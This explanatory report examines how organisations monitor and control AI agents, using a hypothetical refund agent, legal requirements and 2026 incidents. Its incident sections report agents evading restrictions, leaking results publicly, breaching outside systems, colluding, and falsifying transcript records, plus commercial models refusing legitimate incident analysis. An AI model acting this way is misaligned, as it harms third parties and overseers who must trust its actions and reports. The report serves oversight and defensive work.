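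Faster detection helps little if the response is slow, and it can't recover the first payment. Whether the retailer should hold refunds depends on how much money it could get back afterwards and how many legitimate refunds it would hold by mistake.

Suppose the agent would issue five wrongful refunds of $400 a day, and a gate would stop all of them. The gate would also hold 100 legitimate refunds, which cost $8 each to review. If the retailer only watches and recovers a share *r* of the money, it loses

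*5 × $400 × (1 − r) = $2,000 × (1 − r)*

Holding costs 100 × $8 = $800. The two costs are equal when *r* is 60%, so holding is cheaper if the retailer can recover less than that.

| Share recovered | Daily loss if the retailer only watches | Daily cost of holding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000 | $800 | Hold |
| 30% | $1,400 | $800 | Hold |
| 60% | $800 | $800 | Equal |
| 90% | $200 | $800 | Watch |

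The break-even recovery rate depends on the assumptions. If the gate caught only four of the five wrongful refunds, holding would be cheaper only if the recovery rate were below 50%. If the gate caught all five but each wrongly held customer also cost the retailer $5 in lost goodwill, the break-even rate would be 35%.

The calculation also favours watching because it assumes that only the gate incurs the $800. But a retailer that wants to recover money has to find out which refunds were wrongful. If the passive monitor flags the same 100 legitimate refunds and staff review them all, the retailer pays the $800 either way. Holding the refunds then adds only the customers' wait and the need to have reviewers available whenever refunds come in.

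The detector's accuracy matters even more. The company with a million actions a day would wrongly hold 9,999 of them if it let its detector, which has a 1% false-alarm rate, block actions. A rule that compares a refund with its approval makes far fewer such mistakes if the records it uses are sufficient. The retailer can let that rule hold payments and use statistical monitors and language-model judges only to raise alerts.

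Al Shehri found that whether a gate is worth its cost can depend on what the company counts as harm. Intercepting errors was worth 4.5 times the cost of running the gate if every unreliable output counted as harmful, even when the answer happened to be correct, but only about half the cost if only wrong answers counted. The gate stopped 99% of the inputs he had distorted severely but only 2% of those he had distorted mildly, so a retailer shouldn't expect such a gate to protect it from gradual drift.

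The gate's own failures cause further problems in either setting. In Al Shehri's test of about 57,000 requests, a gate that was unavailable 1% of the time released 575 outputs unchecked if it failed open, or wrongly denied 574 correct ones if it failed closed. For the refund agent, failing closed makes sense for large refunds, while small ones could go through and be checked later.

### Mixed designs

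Most organisations don't have to choose one arrangement for everything an agent does. They can watch by default, hold the actions that are hard to undo, and revoke the agent's access if an alert suggests that something is seriously wrong. Bhadane and colleagues use this principle when they are unsure whether an agent's assessment has enough support. Reversible work may continue under monitoring, while irreversible work goes to a person. The retailer might divide its own actions like this:

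| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Watch | It changes nothing |
| Issuing store credit up to $100 | Watch | The retailer can cancel unspent credit |
| Refunding up to $100 to a card | Watch, but hold if the order's total would exceed the limit | Each loss is small, but losses can add up |
| Refunding more than $100 to a card | Hold until a manager approves | The money may be hard to recover |
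| Refusing an instalment application | Watch over several months | Unfair patterns appear only across many decisions |

The retailer has to work out in advance how it would reverse each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every tool with a reversible effect provide an action that undoes it, so that software can reverse a mistake without waiting for a person. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of a file or database record before an agent changes it. Restoring that copy works only for things the organisation controls. It can't recall an email or a payment, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

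A short delay can sometimes make an action reversible. If the retailer sends card refunds to its bank once an hour, a passive monitor has up to an hour to find a wrongful one and cancel it. Customers would hardly notice, because card refunds often take days to arrive. But the monitor has almost no time to check a refund that the agent issues just before the transfer, so the retailer should set a minimum waiting time for each refund.

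A control that holds an action can return it for correction instead of simply refusing it. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who paid with a gift card asks for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard. The agent tries to issue the refund, but a check compares the request with the order's payment history and returns it for correction. The agent explains the rule, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the second request passes. If the check had simply refused the first request, the agent might have tried the same card again.

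Revoking access is useful when the retailer has detected one wrongful refund and expects more. The method affects how quickly it works. If the retailer only stops renewing a credential that lasts five minutes, an agent that issues a refund every two seconds could issue up to 150 more. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch on every request, so the agent's next action fails. A passive layer can't revoke access alone, because it needs permission to disable the agent's account or a gateway that will refuse the agent's requests. A contributor to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says that many companies can score risks or detect anomalies but have nothing in the live workflow that can act on the result.

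Revocation also stops legitimate refunds, so a single doubtful alert shouldn't trigger it. GAAT uses five levels, from 0 for allowing an action to 4 for quarantining the agent, and calculates the response as

*level = min(4, starting level + ⌊recent violations / k⌋)*

The brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is 2, an agent with four recent violations moves up two levels, so an offence that would normally cause an alert (level 1) causes a redirection (level 3). When Pathak and Jain replaced these levels with a choice between allowing and denying, the share of legitimate operations that GAAT wrongly acted on rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. The retailer could still skip the intermediate levels for a clear and costly violation, such as a $5,000 refund without approval. For some systems, the law also requires a way to stop them, regardless of the cost comparison.

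A mixed design can confuse people about which actions the layer could stop. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) therefore requires systems to disclose where they can intercept actions and where they only observe them. If the retailer records this for every refund, an investigator can tell whether the gateway checked and released a payment or the layer had no power to stop it.

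## What has monitoring caught and missed in live use?

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. After each session ends, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) reads a record of everything the agent read and did, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitor grades what it finds by severity, and people review the more serious cases within about 30 minutes.

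By then the agent has already acted. An engineer can often restore a deleted file half an hour later, but can't take back a file that strangers have copied from a public website.

The monitor found agents that disguised commands, used other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and wrote messages meant to manipulate the user. OpenAI attributed most of this to excessive eagerness to finish the task. It found no sabotage, hidden long-term goals or deliberate underperformance. That is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect such behaviour, and a monitor built on the same model as the agent might help the agent hide it. OpenAI also uses older models to review the sessions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

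OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The unmonitored traffic came mostly from custom or local setups, so it wasn't a random sample of what staff do. The figure also excluded agents doing other work, which mattered a great deal a few months later.

### A monitor that can pause a session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, it behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, its instructions were to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, a workplace chat service. After about an hour of trying, it also posted them to a public contest on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI closed the post quickly but couldn't undo the leak, because other contestants had already read it. Six later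 record entries cited the post, including one from an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. The leak did little harm.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from its failures. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. This monitor can pause a running session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It therefore does more than the review described in March, but it also causes some unnecessary interruptions.

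OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

The severity grades are also open to question. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A grade based on what happened partly measures luck, so a company should also record what the agent attempted.

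OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. That finding depends on the same safeguards whose reliability is in question.

### Early alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the day it determined that its own agents were connected to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding, not on research work like this. But its ordinary security tools raised alerts, starting two weeks before the break-in.

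| Date (UTC) | What people learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a shared software server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
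| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unknown AI system | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity at 12:03 | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Credentials found in OpenAI's investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

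Responders investigated the first two alerts and found the right source, but they didn't understand how serious the behaviour was. Network scanning is easy to dismiss when it comes from agents whose assigned task is hacking. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication with one another wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made those early signals its headline.

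Responders acted on the July 19 alert the same day, but took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The restricted account for the retailer's refund agent should therefore have no access to the monitor's passwords.

Stopping the model everywhere, which requires a complete list of what is running, took even longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found another version running with little traffic.

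Hugging Face detected the attack sooner than OpenAI did. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday, July 11, and the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, so detection took at most about five days. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security telemetry, and the company found the intrusion by connecting several signals. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that weekend response had been too slow, although Hugging Face doesn't say how long the first signal went unanswered.

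Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what had happened, which it estimates took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. A retailer that relies on an outside model as its judge could meet the same refusal during an attack.

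A later reconstruction by Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Investigators matched Hugging Face's own logs with logs from an outside code sandbox that the agents had used, so part of the most detailed record of the attack was held outside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild the affected machines. Neither step undid the agents' download of four private code repositories.

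#### Would a better monitor have prevented it?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack, when it knew what to look for. An alert also has to lead to action, and the alerts of June 27 and July 5 didn't stop the tests for long.

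A change in the response rules may therefore matter more than the better monitor. On June 27, the test kept running because nobody had decided to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This will interrupt some legitimate work, and how much depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate, which OpenAI's report doesn't give.

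Outside investigators have checked only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the attack for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

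Wijk and colleagues say little about detection because OpenAI's investigation process was outside the scope of their work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the formal starting date but say virtually all the transcripts they reviewed were from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own account is the only public source on how staff handled the first two alerts.

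Wijk and colleagues also found problems with the records. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. There was also too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A monitor that reads only transcripts would have the same weaknesses.

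### Twelve weeks from access to warning

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service while researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, runs the website. The access happened early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States, so sources differ on the date.

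No monitor at OpenAI led to a response when the access happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the access by August 12. It had turned up in a retrospective review of "billions" of test and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to August 11. OpenAI was able to find the access nearly eight weeks later because it had kept the records.

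| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI found it | 54 days |
| From the discovery until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 30 days |
| From the email until the agency's security staff opened it | 36 hours |

A perfect real-time monitor would have removed only the first 54 days of the delay. If everything afterwards had been handled the same way, the agency would still have learned of the access more than a month late. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator found out later, nine days after the email, according to Information Age.

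ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then wrote to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, a government minister said that staff checked this mailbox once a day and that it often received hoaxes. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI has a slower process for publishing reports about incidents that affect third parties. That may explain why OpenAI didn't publicise the case earlier, but a company can still warn an affected organisation privately.

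Services Australia also missed the access, so neither of the two organisations that the agent's activity passed through raised an alarm that led anyone to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, but the agent had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. In September, the agency could still fix the weakness and delete the test file, but it couldn't undo the agent's access to non-public files. Until the agency learned of the weakness, someone else could also have found and used it.

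If the retailer's payment provider finds through its monitoring that the refund agent has been paying the wrong customers, it should warn a named person at the retailer who will read the message that day. The contract can specify that person and a deadline. It can also require a first warning before the provider has finished investigating, since the retailer may be able to stop further payments in the meantime.

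#### Two hours at Meta

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed data for two hours. That is much shorter than the delays at OpenAI, but it is the length of the exposure, not the time staff took to notice it. If staff noticed in five minutes and spent the rest of the time closing the access, they need a faster response. They need a better detector if they noticed only near the end.

Ending the exposure also doesn't show whether anyone opened the data. An investigator would need a log of who opened it during those two hours. If someone had copied the data, restoring the old permissions wouldn't delete the copy.

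### What does a vendor's alert rate mean?

Codenotary, which sells security software, says that about 7% of the interactions its product monitored in customers' systems raised an alert. An alert shows only that something met the product's conditions for one, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

Those conditions may be very broad. An anomaly could be an unauthorised payment, an unusually long reply or the first use of a new tool. A monitor set to flag the most unusual 7% of interactions would produce this figure even if every agent behaved perfectly. To interpret the number, a buyer needs to know how Codenotary defines an anomaly, how many alerts someone investigated, and how many of those were real faults.

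What a 7% alert rate means depends on how many alerts reviewers confirm. At that rate, the retailer's 5,000 daily refund requests would produce 350 alerts, which would take nearly 12 hours to review at two minutes each. If reviewers confirmed half of them, the agent would have a serious problem and the retailer should probably suspend it. If they confirmed one in 100, the real faults would affect 0.07% of requests, and the retailer would mainly need a better monitor.

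A low alert rate can mislead too. A product that flags 0.1% of interactions may be very precise, or it may process too little of each trace to detect most faults. The vendor can't tell which from the number of its own alerts alone.

### Why the cases don't give a detection rate

A monitor's detection rate depends on how many faults it misses as well as how many it catches, and for live systems the number missed is usually unknown. A monitor that catches 50 faults in a year has a detection rate of 100% if it misses none, 50% if it misses 50, and 5% if it misses 950. Its list of findings would be the same in all three cases.

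A second source of reports can narrow this down a little. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged every problem that employees had independently reported, along with others. If there were 20 such reports, the monitor could have flagged them all and still be missing up to about 14% of problems of that kind, at the usual 95% confidence level. A more serious limitation is that employees report only what they notice, such as an agent deleting their files. An agent that leaves little trace could escape both the employees and the monitor, and the comparison would not reveal it.

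Retrospective searches give a minimum count of the events missed in live use. OpenAI's review of old runs found the Medicare access, so the company's live arrangements missed at least one serious event. The review may have missed others, so dividing its findings by "billions" of runs would show only how often the search found something, which may be less often than agents misbehaved.

The delays are just as hard to generalise from. Any average leaves out faults that nobody has found, and slow detection makes a fault more likely to be left out, so monitoring looks faster than it is. But a break-in that takes weeks to discover attracts far more publicity than a mistake that someone corrects in two minutes, which makes monitoring look slower than it is. Nobody can tell from the published cases which bias is larger.

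The most serious cases also come from OpenAI's own tests, some of which it ran without safeguards that it uses in its products. The company reports from preliminary experiments that the instructions and software used in its coding product can cut the rate of attacks on outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in its research setup. The retailer's refund agent may therefore be less likely to attack another company than the agents in those tests were. The delays in recognising an alert, stopping the system and warning the people affected are more relevant to the retailer, because they depend on staff and procedures that it also needs.

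Inserting known faults, as Mohammadi and Ghafouri did, makes it possible to count the ones that monitors miss. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. If it published how many faults those probes introduced and how many the monitors caught, outsiders could calculate a detection rate for those faults. They could also measure detection delay more fairly, since the delay would be measured from when the probe acted and the missed faults would stay in the count.

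## Do the records satisfy the law and stand up as evidence?

The retailer collects monitoring records mainly for its own staff, but a regulator, a court or a rejected applicant may ask for them. They will want to know whether the retailer kept what the law requires, and whether anyone could have altered the records or left some out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose the retailer also sells to customers in the European Union. The EU AI Act puts most of its monitoring duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of these includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The list would cover the retailer's credit engine unless it consists only of human-written rules, which the Act generally doesn't treat as AI. Handling refunds isn't on the list, so the duties described here wouldn't apply to the refund agent.

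The duties have not started yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

Most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although the exemption is narrower for systems that public authorities use. Adding an external layer that doesn't change the credit engine would probably preserve this exemption, while rebuilding the engine to add logging might end it. This is a legal reason to monitor from outside, but monitoring an exempt engine doesn't make it compliant.

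The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The retailer is only the deployer if it bought its engine, but is both if it built the engine itself.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires | What a passive external layer can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Storage and analysis of the records |
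| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system in use, override its outputs and stop it | Detection of anomalies |
| 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Each keeps the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months | Storage of every log it receives |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, and suspend use and notify others if it may present a risk | Most of the monitoring |
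| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data after sale, under a written plan | Data from the deployers that use the layer |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Early detection and preserved records |

Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It specifies which fields the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. For the credit engine, useful logs would include each applicant's data, the score, the decision, the model version, and any change to the 10% limit.

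Under Article 73, a serious incident can be a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so months of discriminatory refusals by the credit engine might qualify. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did, and normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time to investigate can send an incomplete report first. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare access, twice the normal limit, although this rule didn't apply to that case.

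The provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. If the retailer built its own engine, its engineers should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before repairing anything.

Technical standards will eventually give more detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. At the end of 2025, the international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, were both still drafts. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2, 2026, but the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced the template with guidance.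 A provider that writes its plan early should work from the text of Article 72 and expect to revise it.

### Can an external layer meet Articles 12 and 14?

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", so the system itself must have this capability. If a vendor's credit engine records nothing, the retailer can still get useful logs by capturing applications and scores at a gateway, but the vendor has sold an engine without the required capability.

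The vendor could supply a separate recording program as part of its product. The Act doesn't say where the recording software has to run, so this seems a reasonable way to comply, although no court can test it until the duties begin. The program would still have to record the right events. A gateway that stores only applications and scores could miss a change of model version, which might count as a substantial modification.

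Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its outputs and stay aware of their own tendency to trust those outputs too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state. A passive monitoring layer can't meet all of these requirements, because it helps detect anomalies but can't reverse an output or stop the system.

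A blocking gateway could provide the stop control. Article 14 allows the provider either to build oversight measures into the system or to identify, before sale, measures for the deployer to carry out. The retailer's gateway could therefore count if the vendor's instructions call for one. The retailer would also have to define a safe state for the credit engine, which might mean sending new applications to staff and making sure that no half-processed application is automatically refused.

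*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, argues that an agent's overseers need evidence about each action. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data could use each permission harmlessly, but using all three in sequence could amount to theft. The post recommends that a monitor permit, deny or refer every consequential action and record its reason. It also recommends that risk estimates include their uncertainty, because an estimate of 0.4 with a range of 0.35 to 0.45 supports a firmer decision than one with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

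This is good engineering advice, but the post goes too far in calling these features necessary under the Act. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, and doesn't mention a decision for every action. The post acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical architecture. The post also promotes an open-source tool that works the way it recommends.

In the comments, Remy Wehrung objected that the more basic question is why anyone gave one agent all three permissions. He also warned that a monitor nobody can inspect only moves the secrecy somewhere else. Henri Sirkkavaara replied that without records of what the agent did, outsiders have only the company's word that the agent's permissions were sensible. The retailer can answer both concerns by storing, with the traces, a record of who gave the refund agent each permission and why.

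### Who holds the logs?

If the vendor hosts the credit engine, the provider and the deployer each have part of the evidence. The vendor's logs contain the model version, internal errors and perhaps the factors behind each score. The retailer has the original application, the decision it sent to the customer and, later, the repayments. The Act only requires each company to keep the logs under its control, so both could comply even if neither has a complete record of any decision.

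Article 13 helps a little by requiring the vendor's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. But this doesn't clearly entitle the retailer to every log on the vendor's servers. The vendor, in turn, has to evaluate the engine's performance after sale without knowing who repaid.

A contract can require the vendor to send the model version and score with every response, and the retailer to send back repayment results without customers' names. It should also specify what happens to the logs when the contract ends. The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is too short for a credit engine, because its predictions may be deleted before anyone can compare them with later repayments and defaults.

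The retailer would go from deployer to provider if it put its own name on the vendor's engine or substantially modified it. It would then take on the provider's duties, but it probably wouldn't have the vendor's logs.

### Guidance and law in the United States

Much writing on model monitoring still cites SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance for banks that regulators replaced with SR 26-2 in April 2026. A vendor that advertises its agent monitor as "SR 11-7 compliant" is relying on guidance that no longer applies, and SR 26-2 does not cover agents.

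The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, but the Federal Reserve says supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank that buys a credit model may never receive its code or training data, but the guidance recommends ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis even then. A monitoring layer that works from inputs and outputs suits this situation well. The guidance leaves each bank to choose controls for AI agents through its own risk management.

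The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued that November, partly fills this gap. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, following a recent executive order. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework suggests that examiners consider whether a bank keeps enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and whether it can suspend the system or reverse the harm. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

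These points resemble Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act, but they aren't legal duties. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Banks will probably still have to answer questions about these points. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times in October, said the three federal bank regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment.

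US credit law applies to the retailer even though it isn't a bank. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling her the decision. A rejected applicant is also entitled to specific reasons, and the score alone won't explain the refusal. The layer should therefore store the income and debts that the engine used when it made the decision, because a later credit report may contain different figures.

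Federal agencies have their own rules in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems for declining performance, harmful effects, and changes in the system or its context. They must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing. An external layer could do much of the monitoring, but the agency would still need people who can act on the findings.

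### How a hash chain reveals alterations

The layer might keep every log the law requires, but an administrator could still alter the logs after a complaint. A hash chain makes this harder to hide. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*fingerprint(n) = H(record(n), fingerprint(n − 1))*

Real systems usually use a function called SHA-256. The example here uses a much weaker one that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund in dollars, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from zero. The table shows three refunds and what happens if someone later changes the first from $140 to $90 to hide that it needed approval.

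| Record | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Refund after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 | 140 | **$90** | 90 |
| 2 | $95 | 447 | $95 | 891 |
| 3 | $130 | 29 | $130 | 832 |

For the second record, 31 × 140 + 95 is 4,435, which leaves a remainder of 447. If the administrator changes only the amount, an auditor will find that the first record no longer produces the stored fingerprint of 140. But if he also replaces the stored fingerprints with 90, 891 and 832, the whole chain is consistent again. The auditor can detect this only if she has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 29, that the administrator can't change.

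The retailer could send the latest fingerprint and the number of records to an outside auditor every hour. An administrator could then secretly rewrite only the records added since the last message. The record count makes it easier to tell if he deletes the end of the chain, since the remaining records would still match their fingerprints.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes software that adds chained records at points that ordinary traces often miss, such as when an agent shortens its conversation history or saves something to memory. The software took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds to create each record, and the average record was 524 bytes. The design assumes that the agent can't change the stored records, and it doesn't try to protect against an operator who can. A court may worry most about the operator, because the retailer could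 benefit from changing its own logs.

Shah and Kathrotia also tested how much the contents of the records matter. They ran 240 agent tasks, half with inserted faults. Their full records detected 98.3% of the faulty runs with no false alarms. Spans in OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI detected 23.3% and raised alarms on 35% of the harmless runs, partly because they contained no lasting record of approvals. The test favours the new records, since the faults were of kinds they were designed to capture, but it still shows that recording where information came from is important. Without the links between pieces of content, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, a drop unrelated to hashing.

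A chain also preserves false records. If a bug writes "approved" beside every refund, the fingerprints will still match. They will also match if the agent paid a refund through an unmonitored route, because the chain covers only records that were created. Outsiders can also plant misleading telemetry, which a chain will protect in the same way as genuine records.

US federal courts also give hashes a limited role. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically by comparing hashes, so the retailer may not need a witness to prove the match at trial. The other side can still argue that the original was wrong or incomplete, or that the court shouldn't admit it for some other reason. Shah and Kathrotia similarly point out that tracing a failure to one step doesn't settle who is legally or organisationally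 responsible for it.

### Are any records missing?

Suppose the payment ledger, which doesn't depend on the agent's traces, contains 1,000 refunds for one day. The traces contain 988, each of which matches a different refund in the ledger. The retailer has to explain the other 12. An invented investigation might find the following:

| Explanation | Refunds | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff issued the refund by hand | 6 | The payment service recorded an employee's account |
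| The trace was lost | 3 | The refunds went out while the Collector was down |
| The trace is in the next day's file | 2 | The refund numbers match |
| Unknown | 1 | None so far |

The unknown refund could have come from an unregistered agent or a stolen password, so it deserves attention even if it was only for $20. For the three refunds with lost traces, the ledger shows that the agent paid them but not whether a manager approved them, so someone has to check the approval application.

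The retailer should match individual refund numbers in both directions and check for duplicates, because comparing totals can miss errors. Suppose five of the 988 traces describe refunds that the payment service rejected. Only 983 traces then match a payment, and 17 of the 1,000 payments have no trace. If there were 1,000 traces and 17 of them described rejected refunds, the totals would be equal and the retailer might not notice a problem.

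Even with 98.8% coverage, the missing records may be unusual ones. If the monitor finds three violations among the 988 traced refunds, and nobody has investigated the other 12, the true number could be from 3 to 15. A report to a regulator should give the number of missing records along with the number of violations.

The retailer can't use a payment ledger to check that its records of refused credit are complete, because a refusal moves no money. Its website could instead number credit applications consecutively before sending them to the engine. If the layer has decisions for applications 4,017 and 4,019 but not 4,018, someone can look for the missing one. The customer's copy may be the only independent record of a promise the agent made in a message.

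### What a legal label on a trace proves

Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe a product that adds legal labels to telemetry. Five of the authors give the company Algen.AI as their affiliation, and the paper, published in July, describes their own software but declares no competing interests. Traccia works roughly like this:

1. A library inside the application records its steps as OpenTelemetry spans.
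2. The software adds information such as the system's declared risk level and fingerprints of the input and output.
3. An optional module links each record to an article of the EU AI Act, such as Article 12 for logging or Article 14 for human oversight.
4. The platform combines traces, reviews and incident reports into one file with its own fingerprint, which the customer can give to an auditor.

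This could save a compliance team a lot of searching. An auditor who wants to know how staff reviewed credit decisions could go straight to the records labelled Article 14.

But the label shows only how the software classified a record. In the paper's example, an assistant helps decide loan applications and a person reviews its traces afterwards. A record of that review shows that someone pressed "approve", perhaps after the applicant already had an answer. It doesn't show that the reviewer had the training or time to disagree, or that she could have stopped the system. If a developer enters the wrong risk level at the start, later records will contain the same error.

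Naik and colleagues write that the loan application needs no special compliance code, but their example requires developers to declare a risk level and add safety checks to the application. One of these checks blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. The arrangement is therefore partly an embedded control. They also write that the software doesn't affect the application's performance "in any way", but they report no measurements. The example is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence about how often the records are wrong or incomplete.

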